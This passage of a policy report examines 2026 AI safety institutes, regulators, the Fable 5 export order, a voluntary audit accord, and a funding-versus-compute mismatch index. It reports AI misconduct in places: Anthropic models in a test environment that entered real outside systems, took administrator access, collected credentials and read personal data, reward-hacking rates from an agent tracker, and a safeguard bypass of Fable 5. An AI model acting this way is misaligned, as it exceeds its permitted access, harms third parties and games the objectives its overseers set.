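Reliable testing is therefore expensive. Five attempts at each of the 78 narrow cyber tasks in AISI's analysis would use up to about 1 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, and up to 19.5 billion with a limit of 50 million. AISI is trying to reduce this cost by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Anthropic has offered the American government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. That would allow longer tests, but Anthropic would then be helping to pay for tests of its own models.

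### Who can demand information or stop a model

AISI and CAISI can only make requests. As Transformer points out, no federal agency or developer has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has more influence through its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to request technical documents from developers, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address loss of control, among other large-scale risks. The office can also have a model taken off the European market, as 高 reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,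 whichever is higher. Amendments have delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but the office's powers over general-purpose models are in force.

The office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. A second set of requests, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

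Legal power doesn't guarantee timely information. The Act's parliamentary negotiator, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The office now has a whistleblower tool and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Using the powers may also draw political opposition. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

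California's SB 53 requires disclosure but does not provide for official testing. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. California can therefore legally require information that AISI can only request, but the state depends on the companies' own assessments. Its fines are also far smaller than the European ones.

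| Body | Can require information | Can test without the developer's consent | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | No |
| CAISSI | No | No | No |
| European AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU |
| California, under SB 53 | Yes, including incident reports | No | No |

### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The American government stopped a model in June 2026, but it used export controls, and its testers had little influence. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the order divided the testing among national security organisations instead of giving the central role to the American institute, then called CAISI.

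Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Presenting the government's side, the Center for AI Safety said that an easy way around the safeguards could reasonably alarm a government, because Anthropic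 itself had considered the version without them too dangerous to release publicly.

A technical comparison could have done much to settle the dispute, since the main question was whether the bypass unlocked abilities that other models lacked. The government had people who could make that comparison. American officials and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders couldn't judge whether anyone had compared the models first.

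CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. CAISI could hardly confirm or correct this in public, because the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments that month.

Transformer reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the company agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

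The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated online access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

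Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor, so its consent was probably less voluntary than it looked. Both companies wanted a predictable process. Anthropic even supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair procedure "grounded in technical facts".

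### Company credits for a public laboratory

Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic could together contribute twice as much. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, which are prepaid use of its models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the government's announcement, describes the lab as an independent, non-profit organisation.

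Credits are less useful than the same sum in cash. The lab can't pay a virologist with them or spend OpenAI's credits on Google's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. They also give researchers a reason to build their methods around the donor's products, which makes switching harder when the credits run out.

The conflict of interest would be serious if the lab's job were to judge its donors' models. Its initial work is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and the companies are mainly suppliers for that work. But its mission also includes understanding biological risks that AI makes worse. A researcher who found that an OpenAI model made a pathogen easier to produce would be criticising a company that supplies a large share of the lab's resources. AISI is better placed to report such a finding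 because most of its money comes from the government, although it too needs the companies' goodwill for access.

### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor is to assess the controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

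Auditors could see more than public institutes do, because the accord covers training as well as release. They might learn how a company rewards its agents, which AISI's researchers are not told. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient to keep the contract. Trump described the arrangement to reporters as companies "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

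Auditors whom everybody trusts are also scarce. Many of the best-qualified specialists have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development, and the administration has been wary of them. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Some of the likely auditors have met officials from the American institute, which could give them common technical standards if the White House let it.

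The White House later gave developers until the end of the year to hire auditors, but the division of work between auditors and government was still unsettled in October. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. To verify an audit, officials would need their own technical staff and access to the same model. Otherwise, if an auditor found that an agent could evade monitoring, the government might learn only what the company chose to tell it.

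## Does safety capacity match capability development?

Safety capacity can match capability development in three ways, and none of them guarantees the others. Proportionality means that each country or developer has the same share of safety capacity as of capability development. Coverage means that every country or company developing frontier AI has at least one competent body or team working on its risks. Sufficiency means there is enough safety capacity for the risk, wherever that capacity is located.

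### Two imaginary countries

Suppose country A does 90% of the world's frontier AI development and country B does the other 10%. Suppose too that adequate public safety work would cost $50 million a year in A and $20 million in B, and that even $1 million pays for a small but competent body.

| A's budget | B's budget | Proportional match | Coverage | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $1 million | Yes | Yes | No |
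| $100 million | None | Nearly | No | No |
| $60 million | $60 million | No | Yes | Yes |

If one country does 90% of AI development and another does 10%, safety research budgets of $9 million and $1 million match their shares exactly, but neither country can afford the work it needs. If each spends $60 million instead, the budgets no longer match the shares, but both countries have enough. A proportional match is therefore a poor test of whether anyone is safe. It is more useful for finding countries that develop a lot of AI and leave others to pay for studying the risks.

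### A measure of proportional match

The dissimilarity index measures how far two distributions differ. Sociologists use it to study how unevenly two groups are spread across a city's neighbourhoods. For countries, the formula is:

D = ½ Σ|s − c|

For each country, s is its share of public safety funding and c is its share of capability development. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between s and c across all countries. A value of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete mismatch.

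Halving avoids double counting, because every percentage point that one country has in excess is a point that another lacks. D is the fraction of the money that would have to move between countries for funding shares to match development shares. If A and B each spend $60 million, their funding shares are 50% and 50%, while their development shares are 90% and 10%. Both differences are 40 points, so D is 0.4, and $48 million of the $120 million would have to move from B to A.

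### Where capability development happens

Computing power is a common measure of capability development because frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures.

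China's share of the world's AI computing power is hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put it at 15% of the performance of known computing clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures as lower bounds because China's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by ownership instead, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by then, roughly a third of China's total. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, which figures based on location count toward other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026.

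MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch AI data, gives the European Union a share of less than 5% and has no separate figure for Britain. The calculation below assumes 4% for the EU and 1% for Britain.

### The index for four jurisdictions

The US institute, CAISSI, has a regular appropriation of $10 million a year, and Britain's AISI has £66 million (about $88 million). The European AI Office's safety unit has no known budget, so this comparison uses its €9.08 million research tender (roughly $10 million) instead. The tender probably covers more than one year of research, but it leaves out the salaries of about 40 staff. China has published no comparable budget and is counted as zero for now.

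The four jurisdictions' shares of world computing power add up to 87%. Dividing each share by 87% rescales them to total 100%, so the American share, for example, rises from 72% to 82.8%.

| Jurisdiction | Public safety funding | Funding share (s) | Computing share (c) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million | 9.3% | 82.8% | 73.5 |
| China | None published | 0% | 11.5% | 11.5 |
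| United Kingdom | $88 million | 81.5% | 1.1% | 80.3 |
| European Union | $10 million | 9.3% | 4.6% | 4.7 |

The differences, calculated before rounding, add up to 170 points. Half of that is 85, so D is 0.85. About $92 million of the $108 million would have to move, nearly all of it from Britain to the United States.

The weakest inputs have little effect on this result. Changing how Europe's 5% is split between Britain and the EU has no effect as long as each has a larger share of the money than of the computing power. Tripling the EU's budget gives 0.86. Setting China's share of world computing power anywhere between 5% and 20% gives 0.85 or 0.86, because this only shifts capability between China and the United States, which both have little or no published funding.

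### A second measure of capability

Computing power is an imperfect measure because much of it is not used for frontier development. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and these companies rent chips to many kinds of customers. Epoch AI also notes that a large part of the world's supply is not used by the top developers.

Counting models gives too much weight to small ones if the threshold is too low. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses a dataset that includes any model trained with more than 10²³ operations. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, but a model that barely qualifies counts as much as one that cost a thousand times more to train.

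A stricter measure is the number of leading developers in each country. Of the twelve developers whose best models Epoch AI had scored on its Capabilities Index by mid-August 2026, six were American, five Chinese and one French. This gives capability shares of 50% for the United States, 41.7% for China, 8.3% for the EU and zero for Britain. China's share is more than three times as large as under the previous measure, but D falls only from 0.85 to 0.82.

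Assigning Google DeepMind to Britain, where it has its headquarters, changes the result more. Britain and the EU then have one developer each, the United States and China have five each, and D is 0.74. The mismatch is larger by other measures. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* counts 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and 6 by European ones, which gives a D of 0.86. According to Poleg, the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. If they accounted for all of it, D would be 0.91.

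### What the missing Chinese budgets change

Counting China as zero is almost certainly wrong, since Shanghai AI Laboratory and other state-backed bodies do safety research. The table shows how D would change if China spent $14 million, which is about proportional to its share of computing power, or $100 million. It also includes two changes to Western budgets: the $100 million a year for CAISSI in the draft Great American AI Act, and an extra £40 million a year for AISI, assuming its new £120 million is spread over three years.

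| Assumption | D by computing power | D by leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published budgets only | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| China spends $14 million | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| China spends $100 million | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| United States spends $100 million | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| AISI receives £40 million more | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Missing Chinese budgets matter much more when capability is measured by leading developers than by computing power. China has 41.7% of leading developers, so a large Chinese budget would close much of the gap. By computing power, a $100 million budget would raise China's share of safety funding far above its share of capability, and D would start to rise again. Whatever China spends, D cannot fall below 0.75 by computing power or about 0.48 by leading developers, so the mismatch is large even though its exact size depends on the Chinese figures.

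The changes to Western budgets show the index's use and its main weakness. Giving CAISSI $100 million would roughly halve the mismatch, but giving AISI more money would increase it, even though the world would have more safety research and no country would have less.

D also records who pays for safety research, regardless of whose models are studied. AISI has tested Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, so British taxpayers are paying to study American systems. Allocating AISI's budget by the nationality of the models it tests would lower D considerably, but AISI doesn't publish its spending that way. The index also excludes companies' own safety teams. In the September 2025 field estimate, the American-owned developers had 90 technical safety staff and AISI had 50. An index of both public and private safety capacity would therefore look much more balanced.

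### Coverage of countries and developers

Coverage among countries is better than the index suggests. The United States has CAISI, Britain has AISI, and the European AI Office is responsible for France's Mistral. The exception is China, which has five of the twelve leading developers but no clearly public body whose task is to check their models. AISI and CAISI have tested some Chinese open-weight models, which partly fills the gap, but only after release.

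Coverage is harder to establish among developers. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but they are not the same twelve that the Capabilities Index covers. At least five of the companies in the Index have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX.

A framework is also weak evidence of a competent team. SpaceX has a framework but no visible safety team, and Z.ai reports doing safety work without a framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly meet the stricter standard of having a known team working on severe risks, though several others may meet it too.

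### Do the leading developers have larger safety shares?

Anthropic fits the idea that the most capable developers do proportionally more safety work. It had the highest Capabilities Index score in August 2026 and the largest known share of staff working on safety, about 6% by Glass.ai's broad count. The other three companies in that count averaged a little under 3%.

The pattern does not hold further down the list. OpenAI's best model scored less than a point below Anthropic's, but the field estimate was 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. Google DeepMind and SpaceX also had nearly equal scores, but their known safety work differs greatly. Moonshot ranked third, and nobody has published a count of its safety staff. There are too few companies, and the counts are too uncertain, to conclude that safety shares rise with capability. The pairs with similar scores suggest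 that a company's own choices matter more.

Computing power would be a better basis for this comparison than staff numbers, particularly now that models do some of the safety work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. The estimates do not show what share goes to each developer's safety teams, and developers do not regularly disclose it.

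### The difference in scale

A proportional match between small budgets may achieve little if capability spending is thousands of times larger. Anthropic's share prospectus reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to The Indian Express (2026). CAISSI's regular annual budget would cover about five hours of these costs, and AISI's about 43 hours.

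The gap has since widened. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day. At that rate, CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million would cover a little over two hours of Anthropic's spending. In 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million all year, it would have covered more than eight days. Anthropic's spending is now growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while CAISSI's appropriation stayed the same for three fiscal years.

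These comparisons are easy to misread because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving paying customers, which a public institute doesn't have. An institute that tests finished models also doesn't have to pay to train them. CAISSI could do thorough work with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's budget, but nobody has shown how large that fraction must be. The growth rates are more worrying than the ratio between the budgets, because AISI has found that harder tasks take far more computing power to test properly. A budget that was adequate for testing 2024 models may not pay for one reliable evaluation of an agent that can work for a week.

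There is no agreed figure for how much safety capacity is enough, so the best available evidence is how often things go wrong. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that a third-party test environment allowed internet access despite instructions forbidding it, and that four Anthropic models entered real outside systems without authorisation. The exercises lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment and found no sign that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

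This happened at the developer with the largest known safety share, so even a comparatively large share may not be enough. More safety staff would not necessarily have prevented it, since one person checking the network settings might have been enough. Anthropic afterwards suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. The delay suggests that its security work had fallen behind its plans for that model and that the company was willing to wait for it to catch up.

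### Two earlier surveys of AGI projects

Concern about an imbalance between building AGI and making it safe predates all of the government institutes. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project and describe each by features such as location and interest in safety. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published the survey and later an update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), which was based on searches of journals, conference proceedings, the web, a business database and GitHub.

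The first survey found 45 projects in 30 countries, and the second found 72 in 37. Most of the apparent growth came from better searching, since 24 of the 39 projects new to the second survey had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the field had changed little between the surveys.

They sorted the projects into four categories by their approach to safety. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem without working on it, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concern was mistaken. The fourth category was for projects that had published too little to classify. A project that worked on safety counted as active even if its leaders also dismissed some of the concerns.

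| Engagement with safety | Projects active in 2017 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 4 | 4 |
| Not established | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 72 |

The 2017 column uses the later, fuller list of projects. In both years, only about a quarter of the projects were known to be working on safety. Many of these were run by companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity, while academic projects had done relatively little safety work.

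The United States led 32 of the 72 projects in 2020, China five and Britain four. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not find intense national competition. American organisations took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence. They also found no large government projects, and suggested that governments might mainly become regulators of private AGI development. The institutes founded since 2023 broadly fit that prediction, although most have no regulatory powers.

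The surveys are a poor baseline for measuring proportions because they gave a hobbyist's GitHub project the same weight as DeepMind. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI, were already collaborating on safety research, so weighting projects by size might have made the field look considerably more engaged in safety work. The searches were also mainly in English, so they may have missed Chinese projects. Even so, the surveys show that AGI projects typically did little visible safety work well before the recent surge in spending.

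### A national scorecard and its faults

The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries, published in November 2026, is the most recent comparison of national efforts. It scores the countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators grouped into six dimensions. Assessors placed each country in a tier for each indicator, and the top two tiers mean that the country has "relatively stable arrangements". A dimension's overall result is the share of its country assessments in those two tiers.

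| Dimension | Assessments in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Eleven of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for safety research, the strongest part of the technical dimension. Six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. High-income countries did better overall, but the other two income groups did about as well as each other, so wealth explains only part of the difference.

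The main problem with using these results to judge whether safety capacity matches capability development is that every country counts equally. The result would be the same whether or not the 11 countries with stable safety research included the United States or China, but the consequences for frontier AI would be very different. The scorecard therefore measures how widely certain arrangements have spread, which is closer to coverage than to proportional match. It is also a loose measure of coverage, because many of the 24 countries have no frontier developer.

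It also provides little information about resources. Spending appears in only one indicator, which combines it with organisational structure, willingness to govern and the ability to carry out policy. Seven countries reached its top tiers, and a reader cannot tell whether the others lacked money or something else. Many of the indicators concern AI governance in general, including media oversight and public AI literacy, so a country could improve its score without hiring anyone to study loss of control.

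Some of the scorecard's contributors have an interest in how it portrays governance. They include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as staff of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who helped write it. Contributors from SaferAI, the British Standards Institution and several European universities provide some balance. It would help if a group from another country scored the same 24 governments from the same public documents to see how many tiers changed.

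## Arguments over where safety research should be done

Britain funds far more public safety research than its share of AI development would suggest, and the United States funds far less. Whether this imbalance is a problem depends on where safety research should be done. Some people want it done at the developers, others want it done in public institutes, and a few think that researchers who join a developer make matters worse.

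### Researchers need the newest models

The case for working inside a developer starts from access. Anthropic (2026) restated it in May in the agenda for its in-house Anthropic Institute, which repeats the company's older claim that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Research on the most serious risks needs frontier models.
2. Only the developers have those models.
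3. Developers cannot share them safely.
4. Therefore most of this research should happen inside the developers.

Some people doubt that safety research needs frontier models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that theory, or old models such as GPT-2, would be enough for much of the important work. On this view, more capable models mainly add new dangers, such as deception and a model's awareness of its own situation. This is right about some research. Researchers can use a small model to start developing a method for reading a network's internal numbers, and they can prove a mathematical result without any model. But if deception and situational awareness appear only in more capable models, researchers can't study them in weaker ones.

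The claim that only developers have advanced models is partly out of date, because anyone can download the leading open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far these trailed closed models in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

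AISI found the same matches on short tasks when it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, which suggests that the lower limit had not distorted the comparison. It has less confidence in the network result, which rests on few simulations. A model that stalls in these simulations may lack hacking skill or may be unable to sustain a long plan.

Later measurements roughly agree. Barry applied Epoch AI's cyber index to the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) examined general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

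A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable than the newest closed models. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. These comparisons use models that companies have released or announced, so the gap with the models developers are running internally is probably larger.

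A university team studying how training produces deception can often use a model that matches last winter's frontier. Such a model is also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model. But an institute that needs to know whether next month's model can evade its monitors has to test that model.

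Developers' argument that they cannot share their models safely is strongest when applied to publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them. Publishing weights also makes it harder for a developer to detect and stop misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic caught and banned people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because it runs the model on its own systems. Open weights also have defensive uses. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead.

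Developers can also share a model without publishing it. AISI has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and METR has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo goes much further, proposing a deal between the United States and China under which developers would publish what happens in their training data centres, including architectures and alignment techniques, so that outsiders could do the science. A reader of *AI 2040*, the full version of this plan, objected that published techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. That is a serious objection to publishing training methods, but it has little force against letting twenty vetted outsiders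 work in a developer's offices.

Access therefore gives a good reason for some safety researchers to work on a developer's newest models, but it doesn't settle who should employ them.

### Developers have a stake in the answer

Those who favour public bodies usually begin with conflicts of interest:

1. Developers gain from releasing models.
2. Their managers can overrule safety staff.
3. Public bodies are freer to report bad news.
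4. Therefore public bodies should judge how dangerous a model is.

Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) supports the conclusion and calls on the government to rebuild its expertise. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) makes the same case from the political right, arguing that the American institute has the right focus but too little capacity.

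Few people dispute that developers gain from releasing models, and competition adds to the pressure to do so. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes the institute's co-director, Sarah Myers West, as saying that Anthropic's old policy meant it would stop building models if they became more capable than it could control. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

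Managers have overruled safety staff, as when OpenAI's leaders reportedly refused its Superalignment team the chips it asked for. But a company that writes its own risk assessment may not need to overrule anyone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. These employees may be the people best able to judge whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. METR is a non-profit, so its review also shows that outside scrutiny doesn't have to come from a government.

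The weak point in the case for public bodies is the claim that they are freer. They have no sales targets, but they answer to politicians. In June 2026 the US administration restricted CAISI's publication of model assessments. AISI and CAISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and the finding that it trailed the best closed models was unlikely to embarrass the administration. Industry can also influence public bodies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under OpenAI's proposed federal framework, CAISI would develop its tests with the firms it evaluates.

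Political pressure can also make an assessment too harsh. The AI Futures Project warns of "government malice" in any system that relies on assessors' judgement, because officials could use it to punish a company they dislike and nobody could prove bias. It expects companies to pressure assessors to be lenient.

Public bodies face no fewer pressures than developers, but different ones, which is still a reason to have them. A developer's errors will tend to favour release, while a government's may go either way, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Having institutes in different countries adds some further protection. AISI, for example, kept publishing results for American models after the administration restricted the American institute. The argument doesn't justify taking the judgement away from developers altogether and giving it to one government.

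### Safety staff may help the companies they worry about

Some critics within the AI safety movement think that working at a developer does harm whatever the researcher intends. They have complained, for example, that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Safety work makes a company's products better and its reputation more respectable.
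2. Both help the company build more dangerous models sooner.
3. This harm outweighs the good that the work does.
4. Therefore people who care about safety should not work at developers.

There is good evidence that safety research can help the companies that do it. Training on human feedback made chatbots far more useful, and a visible safety team can help a company argue against stricter laws. It is harder to say whether either has made dangerous models arrive much sooner, because developers with billions of dollars would have looked for other ways to make their products useful.

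Defenders of safety jobs at frontier developers argue that someone worried about the risks should know what is going on inside. They also expect colleagues to take the risks more seriously if they work with someone who does, and they say that only an employee can blow the whistle. Critics accept that last point but doubt that many employees would do it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October gives some support to each side. The three had learned things that outsiders could not, and they had raised concerns before they were dismissed.

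It is nearly impossible to test directly whether the harm outweighs the good, since nobody can observe OpenAI both with and without its safety staff. Comparing companies is a poor substitute, but it suggests what users might lose without such staff. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received.

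In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched a wider comparison, a tracker of how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two best-known models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

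Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, so it would be good for someone else to confirm OpenAI's first place. Google's results are also a reason not to credit safety teams too quickly. Google DeepMind has a well-known safety team, yet one of its models was among the worst for cheating, while two others, from the Gemini 4 family, were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions.

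A better reply to the critics is that a boycott would probably end the research that does most to reduce the risk they care about, because that research does least for products. Customers complain when an agent cheats or obeys a stranger's instructions, so a company would probably keep paying for research on those problems even if every worried employee left. Customers aren't asking for research on whether a future model might resist shutdown, so that work would be more likely to stop.

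### Safety work should grow with capability

Many people who disagree about where safety research belongs agree that there should be more of it as models improve:

1. Models become more dangerous as they become more capable.
2. More safety research reduces the danger.
3. The reduction is worth what capability research and customers give up for it.
4. Therefore safety resources should grow with capability.

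Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The think tank IFP treats "pacing" AI as moving resources from risky research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Developers also accept that danger rises with capability. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more if those systems could build their own successors.

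How much to give up, and who should give it up, is less obvious. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model published in November, divides a developer's stock of computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. At "full speed" they get 50%, 5% and 45%. Total computing power doubles every six months in the model, which covers the 18 months from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms the best human experts.

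The danger is a permanent loss of control, and its rate at any moment is:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

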